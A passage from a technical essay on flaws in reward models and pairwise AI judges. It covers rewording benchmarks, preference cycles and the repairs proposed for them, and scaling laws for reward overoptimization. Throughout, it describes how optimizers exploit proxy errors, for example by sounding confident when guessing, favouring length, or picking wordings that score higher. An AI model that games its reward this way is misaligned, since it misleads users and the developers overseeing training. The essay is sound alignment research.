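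I think this reading is a little generous to the game. By OpenAI's account, the points came from the targets, and there was no separate reward for finishing. If we made those points potential-based and added nothing else, every policy would earn the same total, and the boat would have no reason to race or to circle. The designers would still have to write a reward for finishing, because shaping can only protect such a reward from bad hints.

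The potential may even change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if the agent's arrival in a state and its next departure from that state use the same version of the potential. If they use different versions, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee no longer holds. Something similar can happen to a score when the wording of an answer changes.

### Do reward models score the words or the meaning?

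*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test, a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. It consists of pairs of prompts that look alike but need different responses, such as a question about what RAM stands for and another about ROM. The researchers took the pairs from datasets for question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing, and used a similarity measure to keep those close in wording but not equivalent.

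Each pair allows two tests. The first is whether the reward model, given a prompt, scores the response to that prompt above the response to the other one. The second is whether it scores a given response higher with its original prompt than with the other prompt. Guessing gets 50% on either test. Reward models built on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023, got 53.6% on the first and 49.4% on the second. Three of the researchers, voting on 100 examples, got 82.8% and 81.7%.

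These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and old by current standards. The second test was also hard on the models because Bradley–Terry training compares responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change the fit. Contrast Instructions also does the reverse of rewording, keeping the words nearly the same while changing the meaning. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would fail this test, even though it would pass any test of rewording.

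*reWordBench*, the benchmark that showed how much reward models relied on boxed answers, directly tests the effect of rewording. Wu and colleagues altered the prompts and responses of RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, a paraphrase by a language model, or translation into Spanish and back five times. Changes in a third group, such as renaming the variables in a Python program, are specific to a subject.

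They mostly looked at rankings rather than raw scores, because quotation marks or typos might justify a lower score. If both responses have the same typos, though, the better one should still rank higher. All ten of the leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and many of the changes pushed accuracy below 50%. Among the seven models that scored each response separately, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

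### A pump that works by rewording

Suppose an agent chooses between answers by their scores and will pay a small fee for any swap that raises the score. It holds answer M, which scores 1. Answer N scores 2 in one wording and 0 in another, although both wordings mean the same. A trader can now do the following:

1. Offer N in its high-scoring wording. The agent pays the fee and gives up M, because 2 is more than 1.
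2. Reword N, so that the agent holds an answer that scores 0.
3. Offer M. The agent pays the fee again, because 1 is more than 0.

The agent has M back and has paid two fees, and the trader can start again.

The changes in score are +1, −2 and +1, which add up to zero, so the proof about fixed scores still holds. The agent never accepts a drop in score, but the trader imposes one by rewording what the agent holds. An agent that cared about wordings for their own sake would refuse to let anyone reword its copy of N, or would demand compensation for the 2 points. It would have no preference cycle either, since it would prefer the good wording of N to M, and M to the bad wording of N.

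But if the agent cares only about what the answers mean, the two wordings of N are the same option, just as returning to contract A counted as getting A back in the dean's office. The agent has then paid to swap M for N and paid again to swap N for M, so by its own standard it has lost two fees. This is a money pump with a cycle of two options.

It is also a scoring error. If N has one true value, at least one of its two scores is wrong by at least 1, because they are 2 points apart. This flaw is therefore exploitable in both senses, since a trader can collect fees from it and an optimizer can raise its score by using the higher-scoring wording of N.

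Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a trader could easily find such pairs. They trained a reward model in the standard way and found that its accuracy on chat responses fell from 93.6% to 78.3% when they altered the text. On average, at least 15 pairs in every 100 changed order. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 5 points. When a pair changes order because both answers were reworded, the trader has to reword both too, but the pump works the same way. Some of these paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, since a language model wrote them and the researchers checked only a small number.

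A reward model doesn't hold answers or pay fees, but a system that uses its scores could still money-pump itself without a trader. For example, a writing system might keep whichever of two drafts scores higher and then run the winner through a tool that tidies its style. If the tidying lowers the score enough, the system could swap the same two drafts back and forth, paying for the computing each time.

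### Could all scoring errors be like this?

Someone might argue that coherence is the right way to think about reward models after all. Rephrasing a good answer doesn't make it bad, so when two wordings of an answer get different scores, the scores are inconsistent, and we can spot the mistake without knowing the true reward. An optimizer can exploit these inconsistencies by trying thousands of phrasings of a weak answer and keeping the one that scores highest. If we made the scores agree across all wordings, this would no longer work, and no one would have to label another answer by hand. On this view, a reward model's errors are local incoherences, and making the model coherent would remove them.

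Some evidence supports this. Wu and colleagues trained a second reward model with an added penalty equal to the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly before and after the researchers altered the text.

| Kind of pair | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
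| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty used only paraphrases, but it also helped against changes that the reward model hadn't seen in training. On chat pairs, the loss of accuracy from those changes fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and to train a language model on responses picked this way. Another language model judged the results, and outputs obtained with the reward model trained with the penalty won up to 59% of the time.

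So the view is right about some errors. But on the original text, the steadier reward model was less accurate in all four categories and ranked a third of the difficult chat pairs wrongly. Wu and colleagues say that a perfectly robust reward model of low quality wouldn't be useful. For example, a model that scored every answer 0 would incur no penalty under their method.

A little algebra shows what rewording can't detect. Suppose that the true reward V depends only on an answer's meaning *m*. We can write the score of a particular text *x* as

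*s*(*x*) = V(*m*) + *b*(*m*) + *e*(*x*),

where *b*(*m*) is the average error over all the wordings of that answer, and *e*(*x*) is whatever is left over for this wording. If *x* and *x*′ are two wordings of the same answer, then

*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′).

The steady error *b*(*m*) has cancelled, along with the true reward, so we can't learn *b* by comparing wordings, however many we use. Averaging the score over all the wordings removes *e* and leaves V + *b*. Finding *b* takes information from outside the score, such as a fact-check or human labels on the bad answers that adversarial training turns up.

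### A steady preference for confident falsehoods

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for sounding confident and 1 point for being correct. A confident correct answer scores 3, a confident wrong one 2, a hedged correct one 1, and a hedged wrong one 0. Suppose also that rewording never changes the score if the answer and the degree of confidence stay the same. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "Australia's capital city is Sydney" then both score 2. Such rewording can't change the ranking, so it gives the trader no preference reversal to exploit.

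If a policy has only a 10% chance of being right, a confident guess scores 2.1 points on average and a hedged guess scores 0.1. An optimizer will therefore train the policy to state everything confidently, whether or not it knows the answer.

Real reward models have a preference of this general kind. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared direct answers with the same answers after a phrase such as "I think". It argues that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. All the reward models in the study scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This comparison shows that the preference exists, but not that it would survive every rewording of a confident answer.

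A preference for confident answers may explain the earlier result that responses became more confident and less accurate when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length. They argue that reward models treat stated confidence as a sign of quality and give lower scores to correct answers that hedge, and that the length penalty removed the hedges. They didn't test this explanation directly.

"I think it's Sydney" and "It's Sydney" don't mean quite the same thing, and users have good reason to care about the difference. A defender of the incoherence view could argue that the two give the same answer, so a coherent reward model should score them equally. Equal scores would stop the reward model from punishing honest doubt, but a policy would still not be penalized for sounding sure of a guess. We have to know something about what users want before we can decide which changes of wording should leave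 the score unchanged.

Comparing scores across questions doesn't solve this problem either. The reward model might give a high score to "Sydney" in reply to one prompt and to "Canberra" in reply to another. Those scores would contradict each other if they were beliefs about Australia's capital. But a score can reward confidence as well as truth, so both answers can score highly without any preference cycle.

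*One Bias After Another* also reports that intervening on a direction inside the reward models that captures hedging reduced the bias to some extent in all of them. The researchers knew which way to adjust the models because they had started from the order in which a good reward model should rank the four kinds of answer. They couldn't have got that order by checking the scores against each other.

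## Experiments that measure preference cycles in AI judges and remove them

Researchers look for preference cycles in pairwise judges, which are language models that read a question and two answers and pick the better one. A reward model that scores one answer at a time has no cycles to measure. Developers use pairwise judges to rank models and produce training data, but if every answer loses to some other answer, there is no best answer to train a model toward.

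### How separate verdicts form a cycle

A pairwise judge decides each comparison separately, so its verdict on A and C can be inconsistent with its verdicts on A and B and on B and C. For example, a judge that picks whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and detail can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
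| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Detail | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and detail, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and detail. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces cycles either to merging several aims into one verdict or to inconsistency on a single aim. The inconsistency may be random noise. The three comparisons among three options have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average.

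The order of the answers can also create a cycle. A judge that always picks the answer it reads first will choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C", and C from "C or A".

### Counting the cycles

The simplest method is to count the triples that form a cycle after the judge has compared every pair in a set of answers. If the judge never declares a tie, longer cycles don't need a separate search, because some three of the answers in any longer cycle also form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

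*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) applied this method to 30 articles with eight machine-written summaries each. Four language models compared every pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria. On coherence, the share of cyclic triples ranged from 0.8% for Llama-3.1-70B to 4.1% for Mistral-Small-3.1. But 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion.

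Gupta and Kumar conclude that low averages hide serious inconsistency on particular articles. Part of the contrast arises because each article's eight summaries make 56 triples. At a rate of 0.8%, cycles scattered at random would appear in about 36% of articles, and Llama's appeared in 33%. Mistral's cycles do cluster, since they appeared in only 50% of articles, while random scattering would have put them in about 90%. In Mistral's worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, while a judge choosing at random would average 14.

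The cycle rates in *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) look much higher, at 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The study had language models judge long answers to open-ended questions, asking for each verdict three times and keeping the majority.

But these rates have a different denominator. Jahan and colleagues count a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If the judge picks B both times, the third comparison can't complete a cycle. If the rates are shares of the testable triples, a judge that picks at random would produce cycles in 50% of them, not 25%. Assuming each of the three answers is equally likely to be the middle one, Gemini's 15.3% would then correspond to about 6% of all triples, and GPT-4o's 4.7% to under 2%. Both figures are close to what Gupta and Kumar found.

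Some of these cycles may come from the order in which the answers were presented. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the order, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama-4, but hardly changed for GPT-4o. The judges that were more sensitive to order also had more cycles, but three judges are too few to show whether order causes the cycles.

Zhang and colleagues counted prompts with cycles instead of cyclic triples. They gave a judge, Qwen3-14B, several responses to each of 100 prompts and recorded whether its preferences contained a cycle of any length, a measure from Xu, Ruis, Rocktäschel and Kirk (2025). Both groups found that cycles were frequent once there were enough responses to compare. A larger set of responses contains more triples, so the number of prompts with a cycle rises even if the judge is no worse.

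They also recorded whether some response beat all the others, since a cycle among weak responses needn't prevent a clear winner. Both problems were less common when the judge compared responses on one checklist item at a time than when it gave one verdict on the whole checklist, but neither disappeared. This suggests that merging several aims causes some of the cycles but not all.

All of these judges are old by current standards, and newer ones may have different rates.

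### Fewer cycles, but not many more correct verdicts

In Jahan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had less than a third of Gemini's rate of preference cycles, but it was hardly more accurate. It agreed with the human preference on 69.4% of pairs, compared with 68.4% for Llama-4 and 68.3% for Gemini.

The same study included a much simpler judge, which rated each answer on nine qualities, such as completeness and factuality. Its preferences are transitive because it compared answers by a weighted sum of those ratings. It agreed with people on 68.3% of pairs, the same as the judge with the most cycles. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from noise in the human labels, which would limit the accuracy of any judge.

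When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer in 248 of 419 cases. Llama-4 had more cycles but picked the longer answer less often, in 232 of 431 disagreements. So GPT-4o, the judge with the fewest cycles, still had a consistent bias toward longer answers that an optimizer could exploit.

### Adding up the judge's probabilities

A common way to deal with order effects is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that ties caused most of the inconsistencies it measured. The judge might call A and B a tie, and B and C a tie, but still prefer A to C.

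Their repair uses how confident the judge was in each verdict:

1. Show the judge A first, and record the probability it gives to each outcome: A wins, B wins, or a tie.
2. Show it B first, and record the probabilities again.
3. Add the two probabilities for each outcome, and choose the outcome with the highest total.

For example, suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of winning and B 20% when A comes first, but gives A 40% and B 50% when B comes first. The old method records a tie because the verdicts differ. The new method adds the probabilities from both orders, which gives A 1.1 and B 0.7, so A wins.

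Wang and colleagues tested this on responses to 580 questions from two chat benchmarks. The table shows the share of five-answer sets with at least one inconsistency, and the share of pairs on which the judge matched the reference verdict.

| Judge | Inconsistent sets, before | Inconsistent sets, after | Correct verdicts, before | Correct verdicts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
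| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

We can't compare these with the earlier cycle rates, because each set of five contains ten triples and the count includes contradictions involving ties as well as cycles. Some of the contradictions involving ties are harmless, since a judge that can't see the small difference between A and B, or between B and C, may still see the larger one between A and C.

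The rise in correct verdicts comes partly from how ties are scored. If the reference verdict is that A is better, this measure counts a tie as wrong, so replacing ties with guesses would raise the score even if only half the guesses were right. For Llama-3.1-70B, the repair removed 71% of the inconsistent sets but raised correct verdicts by only 1.2 points.

The repair also doesn't correct errors that the judge makes in both orders. If the judge gives a confident falsehood a 90% chance of winning whether it comes first or second, adding the probabilities gives the falsehood a total of 1.8 out of 2. Cycles also remain possible, because the repair still decides each pair separately.

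Wang and colleagues did train language models with another part of their method. They had the judge score each response out of 100, averaged the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and used these averages to choose which responses the model should learn to prefer. GPT-4o, as grader, preferred the trained Llama model's answers to a reference model's 24.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% for a Llama model trained on scores out of 5. Adjusted for length, the figures were 20.5% and 19.1%, so longer answers may explain more than half of the gain.

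This doesn't test the removal of cycles, because single scores had none to remove. Wang and colleagues didn't optimize against the repaired pairwise judge. The grader was also another AI system.

### Removing the comparisons that close a loop

Another repair filters the comparisons before anyone ranks or trains with them. Suppose a judge compares four answers and reports how strongly it prefers one to another. It prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. It also prefers D to each of the others by 3. (These numbers are invented.)

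To filter them, we draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser and look for loops. The only loop runs from A to B to C and back to A. Removing any of its three arrows would break it, so we drop the weakest, C over A. The remaining comparisons rank the answers D, A, B, C. With many answers, the loops overlap, and a computer searches for the smallest set of arrows whose removal or reversal breaks every loop.

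Gupta and Kumar tested an exact version of this search on the eight summarization systems. They compared the repaired rankings with human rankings for coherence and with rankings based only on each system's number of wins. Their correlations imply these numbers of correctly ordered pairs out of 28.

| Judge | Counting wins | After removing cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23 | 23 |
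| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 | 23 |

The repair gained one pair for Llama and lost one for GPT-4o-mini. Mistral's ranking has no cycles left but is barely better than chance, which would average 14. Gupta and Kumar explain that the cycles were too few and too concentrated for removing them to change the overall ranking. They recommend using cycles to find articles that need a human judge.

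They also asked the same models to score each summary from 1 to 5, which avoids cycles. They used conformal prediction to see how far to trust these scores. On half the data, they measured how far each judge's scores were from the human ratings. They then put a range around each score in the other half, wide enough to contain the human rating at least 90% of the time. For relevance, the ranges covered about three of the five possible scores on average. For fluency, the ranges covered nearly all five, so the judge's score barely narrowed down the human rating. This is partly because nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left few differences for a judge to detect.

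Gupta and Kumar didn't train a model on the filtered comparisons or use them to select outputs. Zhang and colleagues did filter their training data, but for a different purpose. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps in the training signal and found that this improved the final model. They interpret the filter as leaving out cases where the judge wasn't confident. It might also remove many cycles, since cycles tend to arise among answers of similar quality, but it would keep any errors the judge made confidently.

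### A worked repair by least squares

We can also repair the invented judge by fitting a single score to its comparisons. Let *m*ᵢⱼ be the judge's margin for answer *i* over answer *j*. We choose scores *s* that make the gaps between them as close as possible to the margins, by minimizing

Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *m*ᵢⱼ)², summed over all pairs.

Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so we can require the scores to sum to zero. When the judge has compared every pair, each answer's best score is then the sum of its margins divided by the number of answers:

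- D: (3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25
- A: (2 − 1 − 3)/4 = −0.5
- B: (−2 + 2 − 3)/4 = −0.75
- C: (−2 + 1 − 3)/4 = −1

The cycle is gone. The scores rank the answers D, A, B, C, just as filtering did.

| Comparison | Judge's margin | Gap between the scores | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| B over C | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| C over A | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| D over A | 3 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
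| D over B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D over C | 3 | 3.25 | −0.25 |

The last column shows what no single score could express. Around the loop, these leftovers add up to 5, the same total as the judge's margins there. The scores account for almost all of the preference for D.

Now suppose that the true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D, and that D is a confident falsehood the judge can't detect. The original judge got four of the six pairs wrong, because it preferred C to A and preferred D to each of the other answers. The repair corrects the first error and leaves the other three. An optimizer that picks the highest-scoring answer will pick D, the worst of the four, as it would have before the repair.

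### When a single score has to be wrong

Least squares treats the residuals as noise. This is reasonable if the cycle comes from the judge's errors, but not if it reflects what people prefer.

For a finite set of options with no ties, a score can reproduce every preference if and only if the preferences are transitive. Any ranking by numbers is transitive. Conversely, if the preferences are transitive, each option can be scored by how many others it beats. If A beats B, then A also beats everything that B beats, so A gets the higher score. This condition is weaker than Xing's condition for reproducing the exact odds of each choice, because here the score only has to identify which option in each pair is preferred.

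Labelers with consistent preferences can produce a set that fails this test. If each row in the table of accuracy, clarity and detail is one person's ranking, each person's preferences are transitive, but the two-to-one majorities form a cycle, as they did on the company board. If three people each ranked three answers at random, their majorities would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 5.6%.

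Any score that ranks these three answers must contradict at least one majority. A score that ties them shows no preference in three comparisons where two-thirds of the labelers prefer one answer. Removing the cycle therefore adds error if the standard is what most people prefer.

The error in a Bradley–Terry fit can depend on how many comparisons the developers happen to collect for each pair. The fit ties the three answers only if every pair has the same number of comparisons. If the developers collect twice as many comparisons of A and B, with the same two-to-one split, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last, which contradicts two of the three majorities.

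### Keeping the cycle instead

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* avoids this loss by keeping both parts of the preferences. It predicts the margin between answers *i* and *j* as

*r*(*i*) − *r*(*j*) + *c*(*i*, *j*).

The first part is an ordinary score. In the smallest version of the model, the cyclic part *c* places each answer on a circle. An answer beats any other that lies less than half a turn ahead of it, by a margin proportional to the sine of the angle between them. If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by the same amount. The model also learns how much weight to give the cyclic part for each prompt.

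A circle alone can't represent an answer like D, which beats everything in such a cycle, because no point on the circle has A, B and C all within the half turn ahead of it. The score represents D's wins instead. The arithmetic in the least-squares table made the same split, with the fitted scores as *r* and the leftovers as *c*.

The researchers first tested the model on artificial data in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the model learned which response beat the others, and then toward 100% as it learned the cycle. A model that gives each response a single score could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

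The gains on a standard benchmark, RewardBench 2, were much smaller. With Gemma-2B as the base model, average accuracy rose from 55.9% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to 57.6% for the two-part model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 70.1% to 71.0%. Accuracy on mathematics fell in both cases, by 4.4 points on Llama. The two parts also weren't fully separated. For *c* to be purely cyclic, the answers' positions should average to the centre of the circle, but in one trained model the average was about halfway to the edge, so the cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the ordinary ranking.

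The researchers did optimize a policy against this model. The policy wrote several responses to each prompt, the preference model compared them, and training raised the probability of responses that won more than half of their comparisons. The most successful version on Gemma gave extra weight to the score at first and gradually added the cyclic part. Under their formula, the cyclic part had a weight of 0 in the first round and 0.42 in the third, when the score had a weight of 1.58. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the resulting policy won 46.8% of its comparisons, compared with 40.9% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry model.

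GPT models graded these comparisons. The paper reports how well such graders agree with people, but a policy can still gain by exploiting errors that the grader and the preference model share. Keeping the cycle wouldn't help with the invented judge, for example. This kind of training looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time, and always answering D meets that standard because D beats everything else.

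Zhang and colleagues also train with cyclic preferences instead of trying to repair them. Their method, PROSPER, looks for a policy that does well even on its weakest checklist item, against a strong rival that stays close to the starting policy. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with the Qwen3-14B judge. With gpt5-mini as the grader, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 37.1% to 55.4%.

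They also ran tests that don't depend on an AI judge's preferences, to check whether training had damaged other abilities. The average over five of them fell slightly, from 72.6% to 71.7%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the score fell from 68.4% to 66.0%. These tests are far from the tasks used in training, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the chat answers. But the comparison method also ended at 66.0% on TruthfulQA, and it had no cycles to exploit because it combined the checklist scores into one weighted total for each response.

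## Experiments that optimize against a fixed, transitive score

A frozen reward model that gives each output one number has no preference cycles. If outputs get worse as we select more strongly for high scores, a money pump can't explain it, so the score must be overrating some of the outputs. With best-of-*n*, a failure in policy training can't explain it either, because selection doesn't update the policy.

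To see the outputs get worse, researchers need a second, more trustworthy score for each output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a cheap way to get one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and many later experiments copy their design.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracing a smooth curve takes a very large number of judgments, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, instead treated the scores of a large reward model as the true reward. They called it the gold model. The experiment had three steps:

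1. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and always preferred the one it scored higher. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers kept 10,000 of them for testing.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the other comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

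The gold model also gives each output one number, so the standard has no cycles either.

As optimization pressure grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The table shows best-of-*n* results for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" On both scales, 0 is the original language model's average score.

| Answers drawn (*n*) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
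| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 found the right answer, but the proxy, which had only 12 million parameters, scored several wrong answers higher. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions, and on a single question like this one it varies erratically.

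### How far best-of-*n* moves the policy

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the original one. For best-of-*n*, we can calculate it exactly:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats. To derive the formula, we rank all possible outputs by proxy score, assuming no ties, and let *u* be an output's percentile, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of *n* draws lands at or below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *u*^*n*. Best-of-*n* therefore multiplies the probability of an output at percentile *u* by *n* × *u*^(*n* − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-*n* picks, which is log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. That average is −1/*n*,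 which gives the formula.

The divergence is 1.4 nats for *n* = 10, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000. It doesn't depend on the language model or the reward model.

### The shape of the rise and fall

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *R*(*d*) be the average gold score at that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
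- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

They fitted α and β separately for each method and each proxy. The α term is the gold reward the policy gains by moving away from its starting point, and the β term is the loss that eventually outweighs this gain.

For example, suppose that α = 0.6 and β = 0.15 for best-of-*n* (these values are invented). The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, where it is 0.6. The KL divergence there is 4 nats, so the best *n* is about 150. The gold score falls to 0.40 at *n* = 60,000 and to zero at an *n* of about 24 million.

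The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where its predictions were accurate. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at *d* = 0, so it probably doesn't hold near that point.

For the same gain, reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, so we can't use KL to compare optimization pressure between the two methods. They looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

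Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors, stronger selection would keep improving the results. Gao and colleagues expect that the fall happened mainly because optimization reached outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

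*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so I wouldn't read much into the exact formula.

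### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the proxies were barely better than chance, and repeating the same data made almost no difference. Random guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

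Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons *M*, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form *a* + *b*√(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57% for a straight line in *M*.

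This curve implies steeply diminishing returns. A 500-fold increase in comparisons from 300,000 to 150 million would raise the peak only about three-quarters as much as the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well, and statistical tests didn't distinguish between the two.

Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve. In that model,

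gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, *K* is the KL divergence, and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit rises with *K* until *K* reaches log(1 + 2*pM*), and after that only more comparisons can raise it. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 1/1,000, the limit stops rising with *K* at 6.4 nats, or an *n* of about 1,600.

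### Choosing how hard to optimize

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that select among a model's outputs without training it further. It defines the hacking threshold as the amount of selection beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Its method, HedgeTune, estimates this threshold.

Let *r*(*u*) be the true reward of outputs at percentile *u* of the proxy score. HedgeTune looks for the *n* at which drawing slightly more outputs would neither raise nor lower the average true reward. This is the *n* that solves

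∫ *r*(*u*) (1 + *n* log *u*) *u*^(*n* − 1) d*u* = 0, with *u* running from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + *n* log *u* is positive only above the percentile e^(−1/*n*), which is 90.5% for *n* = 10. Drawing slightly more than ten outputs therefore makes us more likely to pick one from the top 9.5% and less likely to pick any other. At the solution, the effects of these two changes cancel.

HedgeTune can also tune gentler methods such as soft best-of-*n*, which draws *n* outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is 0, each output is equally likely to be picked, and if λ is very large, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-*n*.

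Looking for a single solution makes sense only if the true reward has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues go too far in stating that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average either moves in one direction as *n* grows or turns exactly once. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they are between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles or in the top 0.001%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward then rises from 0.10 for a single draw to 0.95 at *n* = 50, falls to 0.08 at *n* = 3,000 and rises again to almost 1 at *n* = 1,000,000. For best-of-*n*, the claim holds if *r*(*u*) rises and then falls only once.

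The first experiment met this condition by design. A small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy score equalled the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the true reward fell linearly as the proxy score rose. As *n* increased, the average true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-*n* with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50.

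The researchers then followed Gao and colleagues' design with trained proxies with 44 million parameters. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained each proxy on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with 25% label noise in some runs, and used it to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak, and soft best-of-*n* could reach that reward without the later fall. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best policy was not to select at all.

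HedgeTune needs the true reward for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting it once from a strong AI judge or a more expensive reward model. HedgeTune would then protect the developer only from errors that the judge or reward model can detect.

### Why ordinary test pairs miss the errors that matter

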